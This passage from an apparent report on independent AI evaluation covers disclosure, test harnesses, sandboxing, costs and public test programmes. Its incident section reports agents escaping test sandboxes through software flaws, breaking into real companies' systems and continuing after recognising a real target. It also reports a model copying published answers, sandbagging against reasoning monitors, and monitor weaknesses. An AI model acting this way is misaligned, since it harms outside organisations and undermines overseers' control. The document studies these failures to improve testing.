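Cotra accepts that full openness isn't possible. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Her argument is weaker for cyber and biological risks than for the loss-of-control risks she discusses, because detailed test evidence about a weapon or an unpatched flaw can itself be dangerous.

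The best compromise is to keep dangerous details and questions still in use private and publish almost everything else, including the eligibility rules, the access and time allowed, the kinds of task, the scoring rules and the known error rates. Where a developer has removed evidence, the evaluator should state whether the conclusion depends on it, as METR did in November. CAISI could report at least this much about its tests without revealing any classified questions.

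### What the records leave out

Developers decide which models to submit for testing, whom to invite and what to give them. They may also control what is published. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its GPT-5.6 report only for confidential material, and the report's conclusions did not change. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

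Even a rarely used veto makes the published record difficult to interpret. If 30 of 100 tests found a serious problem, and developers blocked half of those 30 reports but none of the others, readers would see 85 reports, and only 15 of them (18%) would describe a serious problem. Nothing in METR's account suggests that this happened with GPT-5.6, but nobody can estimate the size of the effect without a list of all the tests that evaluators began.

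A public register could list every test, including those whose results are never published. Evaluators would enter each test when it started, hiding the model's name until release if necessary, and later add whether they had published the results. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason.

Independence is a related problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff for the role and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who generally could not audit people they had lived with or dated. METR has still criticised Anthropic's reports in public. The point about authority is harder to answer,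 because an evaluator that works by invitation can't prevent a release.

Some useful evidence about a model is also available only after release. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it relied partly on the fact that the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Other risks begin before release, because developers use new models inside the company, where a misaligned agent could interfere with research or computer systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a month-long pilot assessment of such agents. Anthropic's August risk report also covers a model that the company does not plan to release, so a test triggered by release would never cover it.

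## What evaluation software can and cannot run

Free software can run text tests and agent tests on most leading models. Its support for sound and video is much more limited, and testers of biological or robot models often have to write their own software. Evaluators have also found it harder than they assumed to contain an agent during a test. In the summer of 2026, several developers and UK AISI reported that agents under test had reached outside systems.

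### The parts of a harness

A harness has six main parts. The dataset holds the test items. An adapter puts each item into the form a particular model accepts and converts the reply back. Tools let the model act, for example by running code or searching files, and those actions take place in the sandbox. The grader scores the result, and the log records what happened.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a voice agent protects customers' records. One item in the dataset contains a recording of a caller asking for someone else's address, and a scoring rule that passes the agent if it does not reveal the address. The adapter sends the model the recording and a list of tools. The model calls the tool for searching the customer database, and the harness searches an invented database inside the sandbox and returns the result. This continues until the model gives a final answer or runs out of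 time. The grader then checks the answer for the address, and the log stores the recording, the searches, the reply and the score.

A fault in any of these parts can be mistaken for a property of the model. If the adapter sends the recording in a format that the model can't read, the model will pass the test because it reveals nothing. A tester would see in the log that the agent never searched the database.

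### Inspect and other harnesses

UK AISI released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. More than 240 people have contributed to it, according to UK AISI. A companion collection offers over 200 ready-made evaluations, mostly of coding, reasoning, knowledge and agents. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, then gave up its own framework, partly because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR runs its evaluations on a cloud platform that it built on Inspect.

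Inspect works with many companies' models, but the kinds of input it can send them vary. UK AISI's *Multimodal*, a page of Inspect's documentation, lists the following support:

| Provider | Images | Audio | Video | PDF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Grok, Bedrock, AzureAI, Groq | Yes | No | No | No |

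A "yes" covers only some of a provider's models. For sound, the page lists only one OpenAI model, gpt-4o-audio-preview, and not the newer GPT-realtime-2 that *RedVox* tested. UK AISI tells users to check each provider's own documentation, so the list may omit models that work. Some gaps come from the providers, since no harness can send video to an API that doesn't accept it.

The only non-text output the page describes is images from certain OpenAI and Google models. When a tester asks GPT-5 for a picture through Inspect, a separate OpenAI image model draws it, so the result is evidence about the two models together. The page does not cover generated speech or video. Because the code is open, a tester could write an adapter for them, but would then have to maintain it as the provider's interface changed.

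EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains an older harness, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. Testers mainly use it to run large numbers of academic benchmarks, often on models whose weights they can load. It can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Inspect is particularly suited to testing agents that use tools over many steps. EleutherAI added experimental support for questions about images in 2024. LMMs-Eval, a separate project that grew out of the same code, also runs video and audio benchmarks. Someone testing a voice agent might therefore need one harness to test how well it processes audio and another to test how it uses tools.

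The tests that these harnesses could run are mostly about text too. *Resources for Model Evaluation Capabilities*, an undated list from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has 25 entries. Of these, 23 cover text, nine cover vision and three cover speech; some cover more than one.

### Gaps for sound, video, biology and robots

Long recordings are awkward to store and replay. Inspect logs images, sound and video by default, but these files can make logs in one of its two formats unwieldy, and testers can leave them out. Without the files, nobody could use the log alone to check whether a grader had judged a clip correctly.

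Testers have to keep their own copies of files they upload to a provider. When Inspect sends sound and video to Gemini, Google stores the files for 48 hours, with a limit of 20 gigabytes per project, and testers can't download them. At 5 megabits per second, the 32,592 five-second clips in *Multi2AV-Safety* would take up about 100 gigabytes, so a tester who wanted Gemini to grade them all would have to upload them in batches.

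A security rule in Inspect makes long files even harder to handle. If a tool produces a picture or video during a test, the message must contain the whole file, not a link to it. This prevents a model from making the harness, which runs outside the sandbox, open private files or visit websites. But the encoding makes each file about a third larger, which is inconvenient for an hour of video. AISI allows links in the original dataset but warns testers to review any dataset they did not write.

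Biological models need a different kind of adapter. A chat adapter would surround the DNA sequence given to a model such as Evo 2 with instructions unlike anything the model was trained on. A common interface would need only a few operations, such as scoring a sequence, completing one and predicting a structure. The Evo 2 team reused ProteinGym, which suggests that testers could also share data and scoring methods.

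Robot models differ from chatbots mainly in timing. A robot model may have to choose a new movement several times a second, and each time the harness must pass it a camera frame, apply its action and advance the simulator. Simulators such as LIBERO and RoboCasa already exist, but one robot model may output the angles of an arm's joints and another the position of its gripper. A simulator built to take angles can't use positions without conversion. To replay a collision, the tester also needs the simulator's exact version, starting state and random settings, which a video of the scene does not contain.

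Some of the missing software probably exists inside companies. OpenAI reported safety tests of Sora, so it must have had a way to send prompts to a video model and record the scores. A company could publish such software without revealing its test questions. Other tools need research first, including reliable graders for clips with sound and for new biological designs.

### Agents that reached outside systems

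Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) describes three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use, host isolation protects the computer that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls what the agent can reach, including the internet. The toolkit has three plug-ins, which provide sandboxes ranging from ordinary software containers to separate virtual machines for high-risk tests.

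Isolation failed in the OpenAI tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to get around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the sandbox's security also depended on a supporting service that the agents could use and that had its own internet access.

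Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models did not have to break out of Irregular's test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it with internet access. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, so they took most of the real systems they found to be part of the exercise. One of the three models recognised that its target was real and stopped, but another carried on.

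OpenAI and Meta soon disclosed similar cases. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" in tests by Irregular, according to *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), and said it would publish a report after its investigation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, counted Meta as the third large developer to report such behaviour.

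In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traced the later disclosures to a single test scenario, in which an invented company's name turned out to match a real website's. Anthropic's other two incidents came from different scenarios.

UK AISI's test, described earlier, allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), ten of 122 runs across seven models went out of bounds, nine by Mythos 5 and one by GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. The sandbox protected the institute's computers but not other people on the internet.

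In two of these cases, the incidents went unnoticed for some time. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, and the company found it in late July. An OpenAI team saw signs of unauthorised internet access in late May, almost two months before the company connected its agents to the break-in. UK AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm only three days after the first out-of-bounds action, and staff contained the actions within about an hour.

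Reading a sample of logs would seldom have helped. A random sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Automated monitors can read every log, but agents in a cyber test are supposed to carry out attacks, and Irregular found that existing monitoring tools flag most of those too. Irregular's incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of normal runs would raise at least 100 false alarms for every real incident.

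### What evaluators changed afterwards

Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cyber tests with no internet access by default and no outside connection except to the model itself (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It also asks testers to confirm this before each evaluation, and to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

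Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt rather than "You do not have internet access". If the second statement is false, it could lead the model to treat real websites as simulated. A clear prompt does not replace a closed network, because a model may ignore the instruction.

Anthropic also wants testers to check that every task has a solution. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that its agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many agents already had the right answer but kept going because they had read the public version of the grader, which applied a second check. OpenAI's own version lacked that check, so the extra attacks could not have raised their scores.

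UK AISI also found faulty task instructions in some of its runs, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most of its evaluations by 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designs them.

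Developers have added monitors that run during tests. Anthropic's monitors can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

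OpenAI believes that its current monitor would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since the company had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. Reasoning monitors also work less well on a model that hides its intentions, as OpenAI's sandbagging test of Astra showed. Neither company mentions in its account making its monitor available to other evaluators, although a small testing firm would struggle to build its own.

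Tighter controls can make a test less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, so an agent without it may fail at an attack it could otherwise carry out. Testers could give the agent a sealed copy of the software it needs, as long as the computer holding the copy is also offline. If a monitor stops a run, the log should record this separately from a failure. Otherwise, a model that often breaks the rules could seem less capable than it is.

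The incidents also exposed a gap in developers' pre-release behaviour tests. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model will stop. This should catch a repeat of this behaviour, but a model could pass and still misbehave in other kinds of impossible task.

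### The Engineering Playbook and other shared guidance

Running a harness on a large scale takes more than the harness. UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook in June 2026 to describe the rest of what it uses, with links to the code where that is open. The Playbook has five layers:

- **Evaluate** covers Inspect and how to build tests that others can repeat.
- **Isolate** covers sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier work.
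- **Connect** sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that an organisation can track its spending and audit what its staff send.
- **Run** provides the computers, data and working environment that researchers use each day.
- **Scale** covers hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

An evaluator can adopt one layer or copy the whole design. UK AISI wrote the Playbook for anyone from a single researcher to a new institute, and says teams usually have to build this kind of infrastructure from scratch. The Playbook would help least with the gaps for speech, biology and robots, where adapters and graders are missing.

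UK AISI's own incident happened about five weeks after it published the Playbook. Its guidelines already advised testers to match the sandbox to the risk, but the institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Written guidance needs to set a date or a level of model ability at which somebody must review it.

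Governments have begun to write their own security advice. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, is for organisations that test models' cyber abilities. It uses "harness" more broadly than most researchers do, to include monitoring, working procedures and supporting infrastructure. It advises testers to limit agents' permissions, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards.

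Irregular plans a white paper on safe cyber testing, and OpenAI (2026) has promised to contribute. Guidance for machines that move is at an earlier stage. Anthropic is previewing a Model Hardware Standard with a first group of laboratories and manufacturers. This shared specification for agents that operate physical devices could make adapters for laboratory equipment easier to write, but a specification for operating a machine does not provide tests of whether an agent operates it safely.

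### Whether shared tools spread errors

If most evaluators use one harness, a fault in it could affect all their results at once. Irregular's faulty scenario reached the tests of several competing developers, which shows that this can happen.

Suppose three evaluators test the same model, and any harness has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault. With three independent harnesses, there is about a 27% chance that at least one result is wrong, but only a 0.1% chance that all three are. If any were wrong, the evaluators would usually see that their results disagreed and look for the cause. With one shared harness, there is a 10% chance that all three results are wrong, and they might agree perfectly.

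Anyone can check open code, and a fault that one user finds can be fixed for everyone, whereas three teams with private harnesses would each have to find their own. Irregular's scenario was not public, so it is a better argument against relying on one private supplier than against open software. But the 240 contributors have not necessarily checked the code for faults. Most people who add a feature have no reason to read the grader's code, and a fault that makes models look safe may attract less attention than one that makes a program crash.

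Openness can also make a benchmark less reliable when the answers are public. Frontier Security, an American testing firm, used UK AISI's public benchmark software to test Kimi, an open-weight model. The model found the published answers online instead of solving the task, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. The sandbox blocked most of the internet but not the site with the answers.

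Evaluators can avoid much of this by sharing the harness and keeping the questions and answers private. They can also run a small sample of items through a second, independently written harness and investigate any disagreement. A simpler check is to replace the model with a short script that always gives a known harmful answer. If the harness reports an attack success rate below 100%, the fault is in the software.

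## The computing cost of an evaluation

Once the software works, an evaluator has to pay for each answer the model produces and for a person or another model to grade it. A hundred thousand short text replies can cost less than $100, while the same number of short video clips can cost more than $100,000. For agent tasks that would take a person several days, the comparison with human performance alone can cost more than $1 million.

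### Adding up the bill

Most of the costs fit one formula:

Total cost = P × R × C × (price per output + grading per output) + human comparison + staff

P is the number of prompts, R is the number of tries per prompt, and C is the number of input combinations. Human comparison means paying people to attempt the same tasks as the model.

A tester who tried 1,000 prompts ten times each with all 11 input combinations in *Multi2AV-Safety* would generate 110,000 outputs. New kinds of input increase this number quickly. Adding a fifth kind to the four in that study would raise the number of combinations from 11 to 26.

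*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists September 2025 prices for text replies. For a million tokens, Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 as input and $0.40 as output, and Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 and $75. Both models are now old, so a tester would need to use current rates, but these figures show how widely prices can vary.

The estimates below assume that each request has 1,000 tokens and each reply has 300, and that the provider charges the text rate for every kind of input. They also assume that one automated grader, with the same token prices, reads each request and reply and writes a 100-token verdict.

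| Item | At Gemini 2.0 Flash prices | At Claude Opus 4.1 prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 110,000 replies | $24 | $4,125 |
| Automated grading | $19 | $2,970 |
| Total | $43 | $7,095 |

The table leaves out written reasoning, which providers usually charge for as output. If the model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, the bill would rise by $220 at the lower price and $41,250 at the higher one.

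Video generators usually charge by the second. Suppose each clip lasts five seconds and a second costs $0.10 on a cheap service and $0.40 on an expensive one. Generating the 110,000 clips would then cost $55,000 on the cheap service and $220,000 on the expensive one. The per-second prices are round numbers for illustration, not any company's list prices.

Human grading, as in *Multi2AV-Safety*, would add a similar amount. If three people graded each clip and spent 30 seconds each, the work would take 2,750 hours and cost $110,000 at $40 an hour. The tester would need about 18 people to finish within 20 working days. Having three people check only 2,000 clips would cost $2,000, but the tester would then depend on automated graders for the rest, and those missed many harmful clips.

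Staff time is the easiest item to underestimate. Kapoor and colleagues found that, before they built a shared harness, setting up a single agent benchmark could take one person a week. They also had to throw out one agent's results from expensive runs because test data had leaked into its instructions. A realistic budget includes money for repeating failed runs.

### What real evaluations have cost

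Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or about $1.84 a run, covering nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They generally ran each combination of model, agent software and benchmark only once. Running each one ten times would have cost around $400,000.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the costs of a slightly later version of the same leaderboard. The figures include fees for model use but not staff costs.

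| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of testing one agent | Highest cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (small version) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| GAIA | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SciCode | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | 307 | $56 | $276 |

Testing a typical agent on all seven would cost about $800, but the highest costs add up to more than $7,600. On the SWE-bench tasks, the price of one attempt ranged from $0.08 to $32, a 400-fold difference. A tester who budgets for an average model could run out of money on the most capable one, which is often the model that most needs testing.

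Published costs are not always comparable. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that inconsistent accounting distorted comparisons between agents on this leaderboard, and recalculated costs from 58,197 records using one standard method.

Cyber tests give agents high token limits. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 steps and paid from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. At $10 a run, five tries at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550, which many small organisations could afford. The cost rises when evaluators add models, settings and harder tasks.

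### Why longer tasks cost more

METR's time horizon compares models with people, so METR has to pay for both. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual procedure. Staff first choose suitable agent software using a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each main task, for about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but software faults, broken tasks and human checks for cheating stretch the work to at least one or two weeks.

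The tasks have also become too easy for the models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. This narrowed the margins of error for recent models. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, already describes the larger set as nearly saturated, and METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

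METR therefore added much longer tasks for its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months.

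Human comparisons become expensive on very long tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. The attempts would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks. If horizons keep doubling every four months and task lengths grow at the same rate, the same comparison would take eight times as many hours a year later.

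The November report also included open-ended work, where software can't simply check the answer. For example, Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evaluators therefore can't yet save much by having a model design tests or do difficult grading.

Paying fewer people to complete the tasks saves money but makes the results less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to include the uncertainty in human completion times, which widened the confidence intervals for models' horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours might be anywhere from about four to 23 hours. The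 doubling time changed by less than 10%. Timing only a few people may therefore be good enough to follow a trend, but not to decide whether one model has crossed a threshold.

METR has also tried comparing people and models by what they achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", the level of spending above which a person is cheaper than an AI agent. The metric counts model use, computing for experiments and human labour in one currency. METR first applied it to a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, in which people spent about $2,500 for each 1% improvement.

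### How a small budget hides an ability

An agent that runs out of tokens gets the same score as one that can't do the task. Agents run out first on long tasks, so a low token limit mainly reduces successes on the hardest tasks.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured this effect on cyber tasks. When the token limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of task that the leading models completed 80% of the time rose from roughly two hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a limit of 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete it.

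The institute found that the computing an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs for the same task. It also estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These estimates rise much faster than the human time does, so they are useful only as a rough warning about very long tasks.

On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain cost more than the last. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If that pattern continued, a 50% success rate would require about 660 million tokens per attempt.

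In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks and added data from two sets of cyber tests. Larger inference compute budgets improved results substantially in cybersecurity, mathematics and some software work, and newer models usually gained more. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

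In one version of their experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each submitted answer was correct and let it try again. This is realistic for an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked, but less so for a novice following advice about a pathogen, who may have no quick way to learn that a step was wrong. Evaluators should therefore choose the budget and the feedback to suit the threat.

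A cheap test could miss results like Anthropic's on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000 in model use. One researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, gave occasional guidance. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. It still isn't practical against the larger versions.

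At $10 a run, the same money would buy 10,000 ordinary cyber runs, but none as long as this attempt. Anthropic's second result, an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, also cost about $100,000 and took a billion output tokens. The first runs ended with Claude reporting that there was nothing easy to find. It succeeded only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking for new ideas. A tester who stopped after the first runs would have wrongly recorded that the model could not find the attack.

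These are two successes, so they don't show how often $100,000 would be enough. If such an attempt worked half the time, a tester would need five failed attempts, costing $500,000 in total, to be 95% confident of not having missed the ability through bad luck. Checking an answer can also take a lot of work. Anthropic could run the HAWK attack to confirm that it worked, but two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in the AES result.

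### Hosted models and rented chips

With a hosted model, an evaluator pays for each call and needs no special hardware. This option is usually the cheapest for short tests, but the evaluator has to trust the host. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice, and that services offering many models could supply compressed versions by default. To test open models on private tasks, METR has to find a host that runs the models correctly and doesn't store the data.

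Running the weights directly avoids these problems and gives access to the model's internal values, but the chips must have enough memory to hold the whole model:

memory for weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model released in late 2025, has about one trillion weights. The table shows what a model of that size needs on Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory.

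| Bytes per weight | Memory for weights | Minimum number of H200 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2,000 GB | 15 |
| 1 | 1,000 GB | 8 |
| 0.5 | 500 GB | 4 |

The model also needs working memory for each conversation, so long agent tasks may require more chips. Storing each weight in fewer bytes saves money, but this compression may weaken the abilities under test if the developer did not design the model for it.

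A standard server holds eight of these chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, it would cost about $4,000 a week, whether or not the evaluator used it the whole time. Retraining takes much more memory. A common method of training every weight needs about 16 bytes per weight, so this model would require at least 114 chips. Evaluators can instead train a small set of added weights, which takes far less memory but may not reveal everything that full retraining would.

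### Who pays, and what they can influence

Developers pay for their own tests, as Anthropic did for HAWK. They also pay some private evaluators or give them computing credit. METR, for example, accepts credit but no payment. Credit makes large tests possible, and it probably costs the developer less than its face value. But a developer that decides how much credit to give also decides how extensively an outsider can test the model. Credit of $5,000 would cover 500 cyber runs at $10 each, but only 5% of an attempt on the scale of HAWK.

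Developers could reduce this problem by agreeing on the amount of credit before testing starts, letting evaluators spend it without approval and allowing them to publish the amount. Even after a generous grant, evaluators would still depend on the developer's goodwill for credit to test the next model.

Grants from foundations or governments make the test more independent of the developer. The funder may still influence which dangers evaluators study, and often sets the budget long before anyone knows how much a new model will cost to run. Because the cost of one task can vary 400-fold, a grant that pays for a thorough test of one model may barely cover a trial of another.

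Evaluators who spend their own money have the most freedom but usually run the smallest tests. Ndzomga notes that the cost of agent benchmarks is a barrier for independent researchers and small laboratories. Even when evaluators are independent, a low budget biases their results, which tends to favour the developer because the model looks less capable. A report should state the spending limit alongside the score, whoever pays for the evaluation.

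### Cheaper tests and what they lose

The simplest way to save money is to repeat each prompt fewer times. In the earlier example, a model answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points with ten tries per question and about 2.8 with one. In the video example, going from ten tries to one would cut the cheaper generation bill from $55,000 to $5,500.

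Running each prompt only once to save computing is a good trade-off for measuring an average score, but a worse one for finding unreliable safeguards. If a prompt produces a harmful clip one time in ten, a single try will miss it 90% of the time, while ten tries will all miss it 35% of the time.

Adaptive sampling repeats prompts more often where repeats seem most useful. A tester might try each prompt twice and make eight more attempts only if the two results differ. In the example above, this would take an average of 4.7 tries per question instead of ten. But after two tries, the tester would still miss the harmful clip 81% of the time. The extra tries also distort a simple average. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, the rate would appear to be 96%. The tester can avoid that error by averaging only the first two tries.

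Testers can also use fewer tasks, because a task that every agent passes, or every agent fails, does little to show which agent is better. Ndzomga kept only tasks that earlier agents had solved in 30% to 70% of attempts, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. A task's information about ability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so a task with a 5% success rate provides about a fifth as much information as one with a 50% rate.

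The shorter tests preserved rankings well. Across different ways of splitting the data, the best task-selection methods had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full benchmarks. Even in the worst case, they put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. The methods were much less reliable at predicting scores. The share of variation they explained fell from 90% to 65% when the test used unfamiliar agent software, and to 54% in another check.

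That loss matters before a release, when the developer usually needs to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, not where it ranks. The method also discards tasks that earlier agents nearly always failed, which are the most likely to reveal a new dangerous ability. It can't shorten a new test because it needs past results. Ndzomga recommends keeping full benchmarks for major changes in capability, and a new leading model may well bring such a change.

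A safer way to save money is to shorten tests that have stopped producing new information. UK AISI now runs models at several budgets and checks whether they still solve harder tasks as the budget rises. If the results have levelled off, as they did on HealthBench, the evaluator can stop and spend the rest of the money elsewhere. If the results are still improving when the money runs out, the score is only a lower bound. The institute is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but short runs could miss an ability that appears only after days of work, as one did with AES.

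## Publicly funded test data, computers and staff

Governments already pay for some of what outside evaluators lack, such as hidden test data, free software and specialist staff. But evaluators also need access to unreleased models, which requires the developer's consent or a law. The American and British testing bodies rely on consent, while the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate models since August 2026.

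### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen (NIST, 2026). Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and receive measurements of how well leading models perform it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and metrics. Any model that works with AITE's interface can take part, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

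In each of the first three tasks, the model receives images and text and answers in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the number of trials and the metric for each task. In mid-August 2026, *AITE Test Results* had scores for only one entry, an open model from autumn 2025 that NIST calls Example Model 1.

| Task | Trials | Metric | Score of Example Model 1 (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
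| Judge whether a chart of electrical measurements shows one quantum dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Judge whether a list of genetic variants in a small region of the genome is correct | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Judge whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost function | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

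Lower scores are better on all three tasks. On the genome task, the error rate averages misses and false alarms, so random guessing would score 0.5. Example Model 1 did slightly worse.

It may have done no better on quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons. The model has to give a probability for each of the three possible answers. Suppose the experts' labels are all-or-nothing and NIST averages the squared errors over the three probabilities. A model that always answered one third for each would then score:

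((1 − 1/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.22

The public safety score is harder to interpret because it is a detection cost, which depends on the penalties for misses and false alarms. It is also imprecise, since the upper end of its interval is more than three times the lower end.

The tasks measure how well a model reads specialised images, not how dangerous it is. A model could check genetic variants perfectly and be no help to someone designing a pathogen. Defense One (2026) nevertheless described AITE as focused on "AI model safety analysis". NIST says it aims to host tests as a neutral party, use unreleased data and measure the state of the art. It warns that results on these tasks may not carry over to new ones.

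AITE could still become useful for safety testing. The public safety task, like an automated video grader's job, is to look at some frames and answer yes or no. A data provider with expert-labelled clips, like those in *Multi2AV-Safety*, could use the programme to measure how many harmful clips each grader misses. The *RedVox* team wanted a hosted platform of this kind for its recordings, but AITE would first have to accept sound.

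Two of its rules make it a poor fit for unreleased models. NIST publishes the results of every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it, which a company may not want before a launch. It also tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, so a developer three weeks from launch could not count on a result in time.

The programme is also very small so far. NIST (2026) plans four phases leading to hundreds of automated tests, but it will accept only a "very limited number" of further tests and models in the first phase. Its road map gives no dates for the later phases, which depend on capacity and on how many organisations take part.

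### Budgets and staff

Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal year 2026, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House asked for this work to be a priority again the following year.

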